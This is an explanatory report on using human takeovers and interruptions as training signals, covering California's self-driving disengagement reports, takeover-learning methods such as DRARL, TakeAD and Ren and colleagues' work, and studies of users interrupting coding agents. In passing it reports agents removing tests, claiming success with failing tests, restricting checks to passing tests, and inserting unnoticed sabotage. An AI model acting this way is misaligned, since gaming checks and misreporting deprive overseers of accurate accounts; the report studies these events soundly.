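From 2014 until April 2026, California required companies that tested self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements every year. A disengagement occurs when the driver or the system switches off the car's self-driving mode. The reports form a large public record of people taking over from a machine, but they contain almost nothing that a developer could train on. The companies' private recordings contain far more usable training data.

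### What companies had to report

Section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered two kinds of event in cars with a test driver. Either the technology failed, or safe operation required the driver to take manual control immediately. For these events, each company had to report:

- whether the car could operate without a driver, and whether it had one at the time
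- the type of road or parking facility
- who started the disengagement: the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger
- the facts that caused it, such as weather, roadworks or a collision, in language a non-technical person could follow

Companies also reported how many miles each car drove itself each month. The rule did not require sensor data, the car's planned path or what the driver did next, so outsiders could not tell from a report when an error had begun.

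The last reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. Test cars drove more than 9 million miles in that period, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026), a press release from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The total for the year before was 4,498,066 miles, as the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) records. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog took figures for three companies from the new data in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*:

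| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The DMV warned that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Comparing these numbers directly would make Zoox look three times as good as Waymo, and Waymo thirty times as good as Nuro.

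Much of the trouble with disengagement data is that companies can define a disengagement differently. If a cyclist wobbles and the test driver brakes, for example, someone at the company has to decide whether safety required it. The Robot Report, a trade publication, noted that each company determined for itself what counted as a disengagement in the 2023 reports. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) had already called disengagements a "messy statistic" for the same reason. Two companies with identical cars would also get different rates if one told its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, and the more careful company would look worse.

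The roads differ too, and the count leaves out a lot of driving. Companies did not have to report tests on private roads, in other states or in simulation, or any driving under a deployment permit, which covers operation beyond testing. A company that moved its most reliable cars from testing to deployment would have removed those cars' miles from its record.

Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 to 646 within a year. A company's own trend is a little easier to interpret than a comparison with a rival, but only if its routes, driver instructions and interpretation of the reporting rule stayed the same. The published counts don't show whether they did.

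### Why California dropped the reports

The California DMV removed its disengagement reporting requirement in regulations that took effect on April 28, 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Section 227.50 was narrower, covering only failures and takeovers that safety required. Given this discrepancy, it is unsurprising that companies also differed on what to count.

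The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to manufacturers, requires monthly reports of system failures during testing with a driver, starting in August 2026. The department defines a system failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the self-driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving. A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to such a failure. Commenters had asked for this measure, partly to avoid the work of reporting routine deactivations. A similar rule requires quarterly reports for cars in regular use at automation Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over.

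The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists hard braking and immobilised vehicles among the new measures. The department's February proposal defined a braking event as a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A sensor can detect such an event without anyone judging whether a driver was right to step in.

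The new definition also has a gap. If a driver takes over because the car pulls out in front of a bus while every sensor and computer is working, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. Such takeovers are among the most valuable for training because they expose bad decisions rather than broken parts.

### Precautionary takeovers in the training data

Takeovers can be good training data even when their count is a poor measure of safety. A regulator comparing companies by that count needs all their drivers to take over at the same threshold. The threshold matters less to a developer, who needs to work out what the car should have done, if the recording includes the road, the other traffic, the car's plan and the driver's response.

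Precautionary takeovers still cause problems in training because the log can't show what would have happened without them. Whether the driver prevented a crash or was merely nervous, the log records the self-driving mode switching off and the driver braking or steering.

The proportion of such cases can be large even when drivers are rarely nervous. Let $e$ be the share of situations in which the car makes a real error and $f$ the share of the others in which the driver takes over anyway. If the driver catches every error, the share of takeovers that were needed is

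$$\frac{e}{e + f(1-e)}$$

Suppose the car gets 1 in 100 merges wrong, and the driver takes over in all of those and in 3% of the rest. About 25% of takeovers follow an error. If the developer improves the car until it gets 1 in 1,000 merges wrong and the driver doesn't become more trusting, the share falls to about 3%. As false alarms become a larger share of takeovers, a method that penalises whatever preceded a takeover, as RLIF does, would mostly penalise good merges.

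### Sorting takeovers by cause

In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) filtered the takeover log before training. They looked for a cause of each takeover in the surrounding traffic and discarded those for which they found none. They started from 2,843 disengagements of robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt representative cases in a driving simulator.

They assume that a policy trained by reinforcement learning tends to fail in situations unlike those it has met before. The method therefore checks whether any nearby road user did something that the policy's own training history would not have led it to expect:

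1. Train a prediction model on the traffic that the policy has already encountered.
2. For each road user in the recording, sample 1,000 predictions of where they will be one second later.
3. Compare the predictions with where the road user went, and mark the moment as unusual if the estimated probability of that position is below 0.01%.
4. Search the recording before the takeover for each road user's first unusual moment.
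5. If there is none, treat the takeover as casual and discard it.

If $e_i(t)$ is the estimated probability of the position that road user $i$ reached one second after time $t$, the cause begins at

$$b_i = \min\{t : e_i(t) < 0.0001\}$$

and ends when the driver takes over. In one case, the model expected a pedestrian to give way, but the pedestrian sped up, so the cause began at that moment.

The policy then trains in simulated versions of the scene. In some episodes, the road user repeats the unusual behaviour exactly. In others, they follow the recording only until $b_i$ and then react to the car according to a driving model, so the policy doesn't learn to expect the worst case every time.

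Zhou and colleagues rebuilt 100 cases of a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road and 100 of a car cutting in sharply. They trained on fewer than 5% of the cases of each type and tested on all 200. Every run passed, ended in a collision, or got stuck.

| Training | Crossing: collisions | Crossing: passed | Cut-in: collisions | Cut-in: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the log, no search for a cause | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
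| Cause placed at a random moment | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| DRARL | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

When the cause was placed at random, the car avoided many collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by driving too cautiously, and it got stuck in 39% of the crossing cases. The team also tried four fixed starting points for the simulation. Starting at the takeover itself gave almost no improvement, which suggests that, in these cases at least, it was too late a point to start learning from. Going further back did not always help more.

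The evidence that the method can recognise an unnecessary takeover is much weaker. Zhou and colleagues treated 2,400 frames of normal driving as if a driver had casually taken over in each, and the method found no cause in 92.5% of them. When they considered only road users within 20 metres, this rose to 99.7%. To imitate a driver who takes over for a reason unrelated to the policy, they also placed rubbish on the road that the car's perception missed and had a planning program stop for it. The method correctly found no fault in the policy in 94.7% of 600 frames. Neither test includes a takeover by a nervous person. Real drivers probably take over unnecessarily when something looks slightly odd, which is also when the method is most likely to find a cause.

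### Takeovers by a program

Developers outside the car companies often have no recordings of real drivers to work with. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, name the lack of public takeover data as the reason why researchers had hardly studied the problem, and they replaced the driver with a program. It follows hand-written rules and reads the exact position of every road user directly from the simulator, so it never misses a pedestrian in the dark. While the learned policy drives, the program watches and takes over in two cases:

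- it detects a risk of collision, or
- its own steering differs from the policy's by more than 0.2.

It then drives for exactly 2 seconds. The team discarded the few segments in which the program itself behaved badly.

TakeAD trains on these segments in two stages. A DAgger stage adds them to the original demonstrations and copies the program's actions. A second stage teaches the policy to prefer the program's action $y_w$ to $y_l$, the action it currently considers most likely:

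$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\big) + \log \sigma(-\gamma)$$

Here $x$ is what the policy observes, $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants (both 0.1). The last term makes the loss zero once the policy ranks the program's action highest, so that case no longer affects training.

After several rounds, the policy's driving score, which combines progress along the route with obedience to traffic rules, rose from 61.82 to 71.39 on 220 simulated test routes. The share of routes it completed on time without a violation rose from 25.35% to 40.83%. In a separate comparison, copying alone raised the score to 63.64, preferences alone to 63.44, and the two stages together to 65.85. According to Liu and colleagues, copying alone is weaker because it does not suppress the unwanted action.

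TakeVLA, a follow-up system presented in *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), trains on the moments before a takeover. A program again takes over in place of a human driver, and the policy is a VLA that generates a short sentence about what to do before it plans a path. There is no expert action to copy for the second before a takeover, so the researchers train only the sentence for that period. If the program took over because it predicted a crash, the model learns to output "Stop now to avoid a collision" up to one second before the takeover, and its planned path tends to follow the sentence. Together with reinforcement learning in reconstructed takeover scenes, this training raised the driving score by 4.93 points to 89.72 and increased the average time to collision, a measure of the safety margin, by 11.76%.

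Those sentences are possible because the program takes over for one of three known reasons: an imminent crash, a failure to slow down behind another car, or getting stuck in traffic. When a human driver takes over, the log usually doesn't include the reason.

TakeAD and TakeVLA therefore show how much a policy can gain from consistent, competent takeovers. They provide no evidence about human drivers, who look away, react late, trust the car too much or too little, and don't hand back control after a fixed two seconds.

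### Shifting drivers' corrections earlier

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses takeovers by ordinary drivers or safety testers supervising production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. At each takeover, the car saves data from the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after, including the sensor readings, the model's planned paths and the driver's response. After removing segments with missing data, the team had 11,162 takeover segments containing about 4 million usable frames.

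In the raw logs, navigation accounted for 35.8% of the takeovers, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. The large share of navigation takeovers is a problem for DRARL. If a car misses its right turn while everyone around it behaves normally, DRARL would find no cause for the takeover and discard it as casual.

The driving model takes in laser scans and images from seven cameras, and proposes 32 paths, each covering the next 6 seconds. It follows the path with the highest confidence and plans again ten times a second. Ordinary imitation trains it to reproduce the 6-second path the car actually drove. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the driver takes control 3 seconds into that path. The path then contains 3 seconds of the car's mistake followed by 3 seconds of the driver swerving, so a model that copies it learns to swerve 3 seconds too late.

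#### Building the candidates

The method looks for a better path to copy. Some of its candidates are the driver's own correction, moved earlier. If $p_t(s)$ is the car's recorded position $s$ seconds after time $t$, and $\delta$ is 0.1 seconds, each shifted path is

$$\tau_{t,j} = \{\,p_t(k\delta + \Delta_j) - p_t(\Delta_j)\,\}_{k=1}^{60}, \qquad \Delta_j = 0.5j \text{ seconds}$$

for $j$ from 1 to 5. In words, the method skips the first $\Delta_j$ seconds of the recording and slides the rest back so that it starts at the car's present position. In the example with the pedestrian, a shift of 2 seconds makes the swerve begin 1 second from now instead of 3. The method rejects a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second or its direction by more than 30 degrees, and uses a random variation of the recorded path instead.

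Shifting the driver's path can take it outside the drivable area. This happens to some shifted paths in two of the four scenes that Ren and colleagues illustrate, for instance on a sharply curved ramp. The candidates therefore also include the model's own 32 paths and three randomly stretched or squeezed versions of each. These also provide alternatives when the driver had no good reason to take over. Together with the recorded path and its shifted versions, there are 134 candidates.

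A correction can sometimes be moved much earlier in software than in driving. The coding agent's user asked for an edit to the test server's settings at step 31, but the same edit would have been just as correct at step 12.

#### Scoring them

A separate network, the scorer, rates how desirable each candidate is in that scene. One part of its training rewards it for picking the candidate closest to what the car or the driver did. This part counts fully for ordinary self-driving and for the driver's steps after a takeover, but only one tenth as much for the 6 seconds before one. The method therefore treats the car's driving as approved when the driver doesn't intervene, except just before a takeover.

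The other part applies only to those 6 seconds. It lowers the score $s(\tau^*)$ of the recorded path relative to $\tilde s$, an average over the alternatives that gives high scores extra weight:

$$L = \log\big(1 + e^{\,s(\tau^*) - \tilde s}\big)$$

This loss treats a recorded path that led to a takeover as probably worse than the alternatives, without specifying which alternative was right. The assumption applies to every takeover, including precautionary ones, so the scorer has to rely on its other training to identify when the recorded path was fine.

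If $\hat\tau$ is the highest-scoring candidate and $t_o$ the time of the takeover, the path to copy becomes

$$\bar\tau_t = \begin{cases} \hat\tau & \text{if } 0 < t_o - t \leq 6 \text{ s and } s(\hat\tau) - s(\tau^*) > 0.1 \\ \tau^* & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The last step retrains only the parts of the driving model that propose and select paths. The scorer never runs in the car.

#### Results

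Ren and colleagues tested the models on takeovers held out of training. They rebuilt the scenes with 4D Gaussian splatting, which turns recordings of a moving scene into a model that a computer can render from new viewpoints. This let the simulated car leave the recorded path and still receive realistic camera images. Of the 596 scenarios, 587 gave valid runs for every method. Success rates were as follows.

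| Scenario | Valid runs | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

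Copying the drivers' actions, including their late reactions, solved 26 more scenarios than the deployed model, so even imperfect takeovers were useful. The full method solved 37 more than copying did. When another car cut in, copying solved five fewer scenarios out of 245 than the deployed model. That could be chance, but it could also be because some of those takeovers were late or unnecessary. Optimising the recorded path with hand-written costs reached 71.89%, and using the scorer directly as a reward reached 77.34%.

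The deployed model got through 71% of these scenarios in simulation without intervention, even though all of them come from real takeovers. That suggests many of the drivers were not preventing a crash. Their takeovers may still have been necessary, for example to correct a missed turn. In addition, the other cars in the simulation repeat their recorded movements, which may include making room for the driver's manoeuvre.

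#### What produced the gain

With shifted corrections alone, and no random variations of the model's own paths, success fell from 81.48% to 73.23%, below what direct imitation reached on a nearly identical set of scenarios. Increasing the number of variations per path from three to five also lowered success, to 78.62%.

The size of the shifts also mattered. With only the half-second shift, success was 75.25%. Adding shifts of up to 1.5 seconds raised it to 75.93%, and adding those of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised it to 81.48%. One explanation is that drivers often began their correction 2 seconds or more after a good driver in full control would have. But the jump is oddly sudden, and the team didn't test shifts longer than 2.5 seconds, so these numbers give only a rough idea of the lag.

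Ren and colleagues also used human data to test TakeAD's central assumption, that the recorded takeover path is the better one. On the same scenarios, their scorer's success rate was 76.31% when trained with preference pairs modelled on TakeAD and 81.39% with their own version. With neither kind of preference, it was 77.16%. Treating the expert as right worked when the expert was a program with perfect perception, but it made the scorer slightly worse when the expert was a person who might have stepped in late.

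Replacing fewer paths also helped. The full method replaced 34.39% of the paths in the 6 seconds before a takeover. Removing the 6-second limit and the 0.1 margin raised that share to 77.87% and lowered success to 79.36%. The scorer also keeps a recorded path when no candidate is clearly better, so the number of paths left unchanged doesn't measure how many takeovers were unnecessary.

#### Limits of the reconstructed scenes

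The study did not test the updated model on real roads. In the simulation, other cars repeat their recorded movements even when they would have braked for the new manoeuvre, which can turn a good decision into a collision or hide the danger of a bad one. Ren and colleagues list checks for valid output and for collisions with moving objects, obstacles and kerbs, but not for missed turns. Navigation was the most common reason for takeovers in the logs, so the improvement may be weak evidence of better performance in those cases.

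Every test scenario also comes from a takeover, so a model that had become too cautious in everyday traffic could still do well on the tests. DRARL's randomly placed causes produced such a model. Detecting this excess caution would require tests on long stretches of ordinary driving without takeovers.

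## How often and why users interrupt software agents

Unlike a safety driver, who has to watch the road, someone who gives a task to a coding agent can read email until it finishes. The agent also takes more steps than most people could follow. When users step in, they usually type a sentence instead of doing the next step themselves. All of this makes it harder to tell what prompted an interruption.

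### Supervising without watching

In Claude Code, a turn is everything the agent does from when a user sends a message until the agent next stops, and a session is a series of turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 sessions. Each message set off about 10 actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and some set off over 100. The agent wrote about 2,400 words per turn. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports that coding agents produce 33.9 to 46.8 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, while adults read about 5.3. Even an attentive user therefore soon falls behind.

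Many users don't watch their agents closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watched the output and stepped in when needed. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% of the practitioners surveyed let the agent run with little active monitoring, and 31.8% paid less attention once it had worked reliably several times. Most of the developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched in real time. Some noticed trouble from indirect signs such as an unusually long run, much as people supervising robots react to stalled progress.

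The same person may watch an agent at one moment and not the next. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular agent users for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. Ten often watched the agent work, and eleven switched to other tasks while they waited. One saw an agent "looking at the wrong folder" and stopped it, but participants mostly found the agent's running record of its work illegible.

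If a user checks the screen only every 20 steps and notices any error as soon as they look, the timing of an interruption mostly depends on when they checked. When errors are rare, the error that prompted the interruption is about equally likely to have begun at any of the last 20 steps.

Users who check an agent's work can still miss serious problems. *ParallelPilot* cites an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that the agent had inserted.

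Developers mostly correct agents by writing to them. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for pushback, meaning messages in which a developer corrects or rejects the agent's work or reports a failure in it, and found 16,118 episodes. The logs showed how the problem ended in only 9% of these episodes. Within that group, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91% of cases, and the developer took over in 5.5%. Takeovers are probably more common than that, since a developer who quietly repairs the code in an editor leaves no trace in the conversation.

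### Experience and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with around 10 sessions of Claude Code experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also turned on full automatic approval, which lets the agent act without requesting permission, more often. Its use rose from roughly 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions.

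Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens and so have less reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. It also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving actions one by one. People who reach 750 sessions and those who gave up after 10 may also have differed from the start.

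If Anthropic is right, the same objection can be recorded differently depending on the user's experience. A beginner refuses a specific proposed action, while an experienced user interrupts some time later, and the interruption doesn't show which action they disliked. A training set made only of interruptions would miss many of the beginners' objections.

Approvals are less informative than refusals, since 64% of developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so how carefully someone reads the code is a poor guide to how carefully they approve actions.

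At about 10 actions per turn, interrupting 5% of turns works out to one interruption per 200 actions, and interrupting 9% works out to one per 110. The rate also depends on the agent. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Logs collected over several months therefore mix agents that people interrupted for different reasons.

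### Interruptions and pushback in SWE-chat

Anthropic's logs are private, but *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller, public collection. Its sessions come from open-source developers who had installed a tool that publishes their conversations with coding agents alongside their code. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions, with over 229,000 user messages and 2 million agent actions.

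In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after another 45.7%, for a total of 50.2%. Pushback was thus about ten times as common as interruption, and when it came, the error could have begun at any step of that turn or an earlier one. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns.

Baumann and colleagues sort messages that don't follow an interruption into four categories:

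- **Correction:** the user supplies missing context, points out a mistake, or changes the requirements or direction.
- **Rejection:** the user refuses or reverts the work without saying what would be right.
- **Failure report:** the user says that the result doesn't work.
- **Non-pushback:** the user asks a question, adds a task or otherwise carries on.

The first category is broader than its name suggests. The sorting model's instructions give "on second thought, skip the tests" as an example of a correction, but the agent did nothing wrong there, so the 45.7% figure is not an error rate.

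#### How reliable the labels are

Two of the researchers first agreed on the labels for 10 messages and then labelled another 90 separately. They chose the same one of the four categories for 80 of the 90, and agreed on whether a message was pushback at all for 85. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For the yes-or-no question, $p_o$ was 94%, $p_e$ was about 50% and $\kappa$ was 0.89, which is high and shows that people can recognise pushback.

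The model that labelled the full dataset matched the labels two researchers settled on for 100 messages 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback and 67% of the time on its category. A larger model scored 83% and 74%, but the team judged it too expensive because each label requires reading the whole session up to that message. If the smaller model is wrong 21% of the time and all its errors run in one direction, the true pushback rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. Errors in both directions would partly cancel, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller. Baumann and colleagues advise against taking the labels at face value.

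#### Why the figures differ from Anthropic's

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Users | Interactive Claude Code users in general | Open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions |
| Turns interrupted | 5% (new users) to about 9% (experienced users) | 4.5% |
| Agent's questions | More common than interruptions | About 3% of turns, less common than interruptions |
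| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |

The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters of a new tool, and about 16% of sessions come from the repository of the company that makes it. Their interruption rate is closer to that of Anthropic's beginners than to that of its experienced users, although one would expect such people to resemble the experienced users. This may be partly because the tool publishes a session only when the developer saves code from it, so a user who interrupts the agent and gives up may never appear in the data. Shorter turns also leave less time to interrupt.

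The two studies may differ on questions partly because they define them differently. Anthropic's reasons why Claude stops itself include offering a choice between approaches (35%), gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%) and requesting missing credentials or access (12%). Baumann and colleagues illustrate their category with a dedicated tool for asking the user questions, so a question at the end of an ordinary reply may not count. The models also changed between the two periods, and neither study separates the effect of that change from other effects.

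### Reasons for interrupting

The log of an interruption often contains clues to its cause. In one SWE-chat session, the user asked for a change to a README file, a project's introductory document, and the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. Anthropic had Claude read a sample of 500,000 interruptions with the surrounding session and group the reasons. The second column below gives the published shares, and the last two total the interruptions that could be a judgment of the agent's recent steps.

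| Reason | Share | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| The user had received enough help to go on alone | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or deploying | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| To change requirements mid-task | 5% | 0% | 0% |
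| Not listed | 32% | 0% | 32% |
| Total | 100% | 32% | 81% |

Anthropic published only the common reasons, which add up to 68%. The high estimate counts every interruption with an unlisted reason as a complaint about the agent's work, and the low estimate counts none of them.

The share of interruptions prompted by bad work could be below the low estimate of 32%, because the category behind that estimate combines corrections with missing context. A user who types the name of an internal server, for example, may be supplying a fact that the agent had no way to find. If half the category were like that, the low estimate would fall to 16%, and the published figures don't rule out a lower one. The maximum of 81% is more reliable, because it depends only on Claude having correctly recognised the 19% of interruptions that had nothing to do with bad work.

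That is still an assumption, because users didn't state these reasons and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the conversations to check. Causes are hard to judge even when the conversation can be read. In the study by Tang and colleagues, two of the researchers labelled the causes of 100 pushback episodes and agreed on 65% of them. Their model matched the final human labels 72% of the time, and across the full set it could not determine a cause in 27% of episodes.

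The survey by Wu and colleagues is less favorable to agents. Asked why they intervene, 65% of developers said that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% that it had changed more than they asked. Fewer mentioned files the agent shouldn't touch (35%) or risky commands (34%). These are percentages of developers, not interruptions, so someone who stopped a risky command once in a year counts as much as someone who does so daily. We therefore can't use the survey to narrow the range of 32% to 81%.

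#### Verdicts on the last steps

A user who complains about the agent's work may be reacting to a mistake it made many steps earlier. The interruption over the wrong configuration file, for example, would belong to the 32% for context or corrections, but the bad edit came 19 steps before it. "Slow, hanging or excessive" does describe the latest steps, but a test suite that takes ten minutes to run isn't a mistake by the agent. The two reasons can also combine, since a user may check on the agent because it is slow and only then find the wrong edit.

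When a user rejects a plan, the timing of the interruption shows more directly what the user objected to. In 14.7% of the interrupted turns in SWE-chat, the agent's last action was the one that ends planning and begins the work, although this action makes up only 0.1% of all agent actions. Baumann and colleagues infer that users had seen the plan and wanted to redirect the agent before it changed any code. In these cases the user is probably objecting to the plan, though the misunderstanding behind it may have begun much earlier.

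#### Events that would count as errors by mistake

A training rule that treats every interruption as an error, as RLIF's penalty does, would mislabel several kinds of event:

- The agent has already given the user what they needed. A penalty here falls on success.
- The user wants to test, commit or deploy the work personally.
- The user changes the requirements, so steps that were right under the old request look wrong under the new one.
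- A command hangs because of the network or the user's computer.
- The user adds a fact that the agent could not have looked up. If there was a mistake, it was not asking, which may have happened many steps earlier.

The first three make up 19% of interruptions, so at least that share of penalties would punish an agent for something other than bad work. The last two are counted within larger categories, and their size is unknown. Users who have received enough help tend to stop the agent just after it has been useful, so these mistaken penalties are not random, and comparing many runs can't be relied on to average them out.

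### Twenty-nine interventions in full

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) prints every message the human supervisor sent, whereas most studies of coding agents report only totals. The paper's system, Reboot, uses a team of Claude Code agents to rewrite C programs in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Some agents translate, others check the results, and a manager agent coordinates them. Reboot translated six programs in about 291 hours of running time. The supervisor intervened 29 times, for roughly five minutes each time, and never edited the code.

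| Category | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task clarification | 10 | An agent reported success with 134 of 191 tests passing, and the user replied that all had to pass |
| Workflow clarification | 7 | The agents reached a limit of ten rounds while still making progress, and the user lifted the limit |
| Agent misbehaviour | 6 | A checking agent removed 21 tests that it should have carried over |
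| Design decision | 3 | The user chose which system functions the Rust version would leave out |
| Technical fault | 3 | An agent timed out, and the user restarted it |

By the study's own labels, only the six messages about misbehaviour, or 21% of the 29, are criticisms of the agents. Those labels are debatable, since an agent that reports success with 57 tests failing has made a mistake even if the study doesn't class it as misbehaviour. Eleven messages contain no complaint about the agents' work. Three dealt with technical faults, three lifted round limits, and three relaxed a rule on test coverage. One approved carrying on despite a failing test, and one ordered a check of a test that an agent suspected was faulty. At most 18 messages, or 62%, are therefore criticisms. The range from 21% to 62% is about as wide as the one from Anthropic's table, even though the full text of these messages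 is available.

Wang and colleagues say that better instructions to the manager agent, or better rules for handling its requests, could in principle have prevented everything except the design decisions. On that view, some errors began before the agents started work, and the remedy is to rewrite the instructions rather than penalise an action.

Users' messages don't always identify the error. In one case, test coverage was still 11% too low after five rounds of repairs. The user replied that the agent had either removed 125 tests without checking them carefully or not finished removing the code they tested. The agent then had to investigate both possibilities. Other replies, such as an instruction to handle a problem the same way as another kind of case, make sense only with the rest of the log.

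The study is a limited guide to ordinary users. One author handled all the interventions, and the system decided when to ask for help. It asked 125 times, and another agent answered 96 of those requests on the user's behalf. We therefore can't tell from the log how soon a person would have noticed a problem unprompted.

It does show how much can go wrong without an intervention. All six finished programs passed every test available to the agents, but only 62% to 92% of a separate set hidden from them. Nobody had intervened over the errors behind those failures. In a comparison run that tried to translate the largest program in one go, the manager agent told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed. That run had only two interventions in almost 20 hours, and its translation passed 50 of the 83 tests provided.

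## Whether people intervene consistently enough to train on

Two people can interrupt an agent equally often for very different reasons. Suppose 10% of an agent's turns contain an error. User A interrupts 60% of the bad turns and 1% of the good ones, while user B interrupts 15% of the bad turns and 6% of the good ones. Both interrupt 6.9% of all turns, so we can't distinguish them by counting interruptions.

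Let $e$ be the share of turns with an error, $h$ the share of those turns that a user interrupts, and $f$ the share of good turns they interrupt. Then

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{interruption}) = \frac{he}{he + f(1-e)}$$

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{(1-h)e}{(1-h)e + (1-f)(1-e)}$$

A's interruptions follow an error 87% of the time, and B's only 22% of the time. The chance of an error falls from 10% to 4.3% when A stays silent but only to 9.1% when B does, so B's silence is almost useless as a sign of approval. The table also includes a user C, who distinguishes errors from sound work about as well as A but is more patient.

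| User | Bad turns interrupted | Good turns interrupted | All turns interrupted | Interruptions that follow an error | Uninterrupted turns with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 6.9% | 87% | 4.3% |
| B | 15% | 6% | 6.9% | 22% | 9.1% |
| C | 40% | 0.2% | 4.2% | 96% | 6.3% |

A and C differ in their threshold for stepping in, and a developer who knew both thresholds could correct for the difference in training. B is poor at telling good turns from bad ones, and adjusting the threshold can't fix that. If a developer pools equal amounts of data from A and B, an interruption follows an error 54% of the time, which is far below the rate for A and far above the rate for B.

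Interventions can be inconsistent between people, within one person over time, and across tasks. Any log from real use mixes all three.

### Twenty-seven people watching the same robot

The most direct way to compare people is to show them identical behaviour. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 staff and doctoral students from two Australian institutions watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. The researchers had recorded its movements in advance, so everyone saw the same run until they intervened. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers later continued the simulation from there to see how much of the tunnel the robot would cover.

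Eleven participants were novices, eleven had some background in robotics or AI, and five were experienced. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, usually citing a visible cue, such as the robot standing still or being stuck near a wall. Experienced operators gave the robot more time to free itself and tended to step in because it was exploring inefficiently. One of them thought afterwards that the robot might have recovered with more time.

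People may agree roughly on what to look for but differ in how long they wait before intervening. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, all eight supervisors tended to react to stalled progress.

By the study's variance figures, expertise explains only about 7% of the variation in timing, while the choice of tunnel explains about 30%. The rest, over 60%, comes from differences between people at the same level of expertise and from chance. This remaining variation has a standard deviation of about 107 seconds, even though everyone watched the same recordings. The statistical test also seems to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person supplied four, so the evidence for an effect of expertise is weaker than it looks.

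The novices' timing appeared less scattered than the other groups', but the study's test for unequal spread found no significant difference. Even if the novices were more consistent, their interventions were less useful. The robot did not cover significantly more area after a novice stepped in than it did alone, but it did cover more after someone from the other two groups stepped in. Experienced operators pointed the robot away from the obstacle, whereas novices and intermediates often pointed it in a direction that led to detours.

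Confidence is a poor guide to whose interventions to weight more heavily. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, intermediates 4.2 and experienced operators 6.8.

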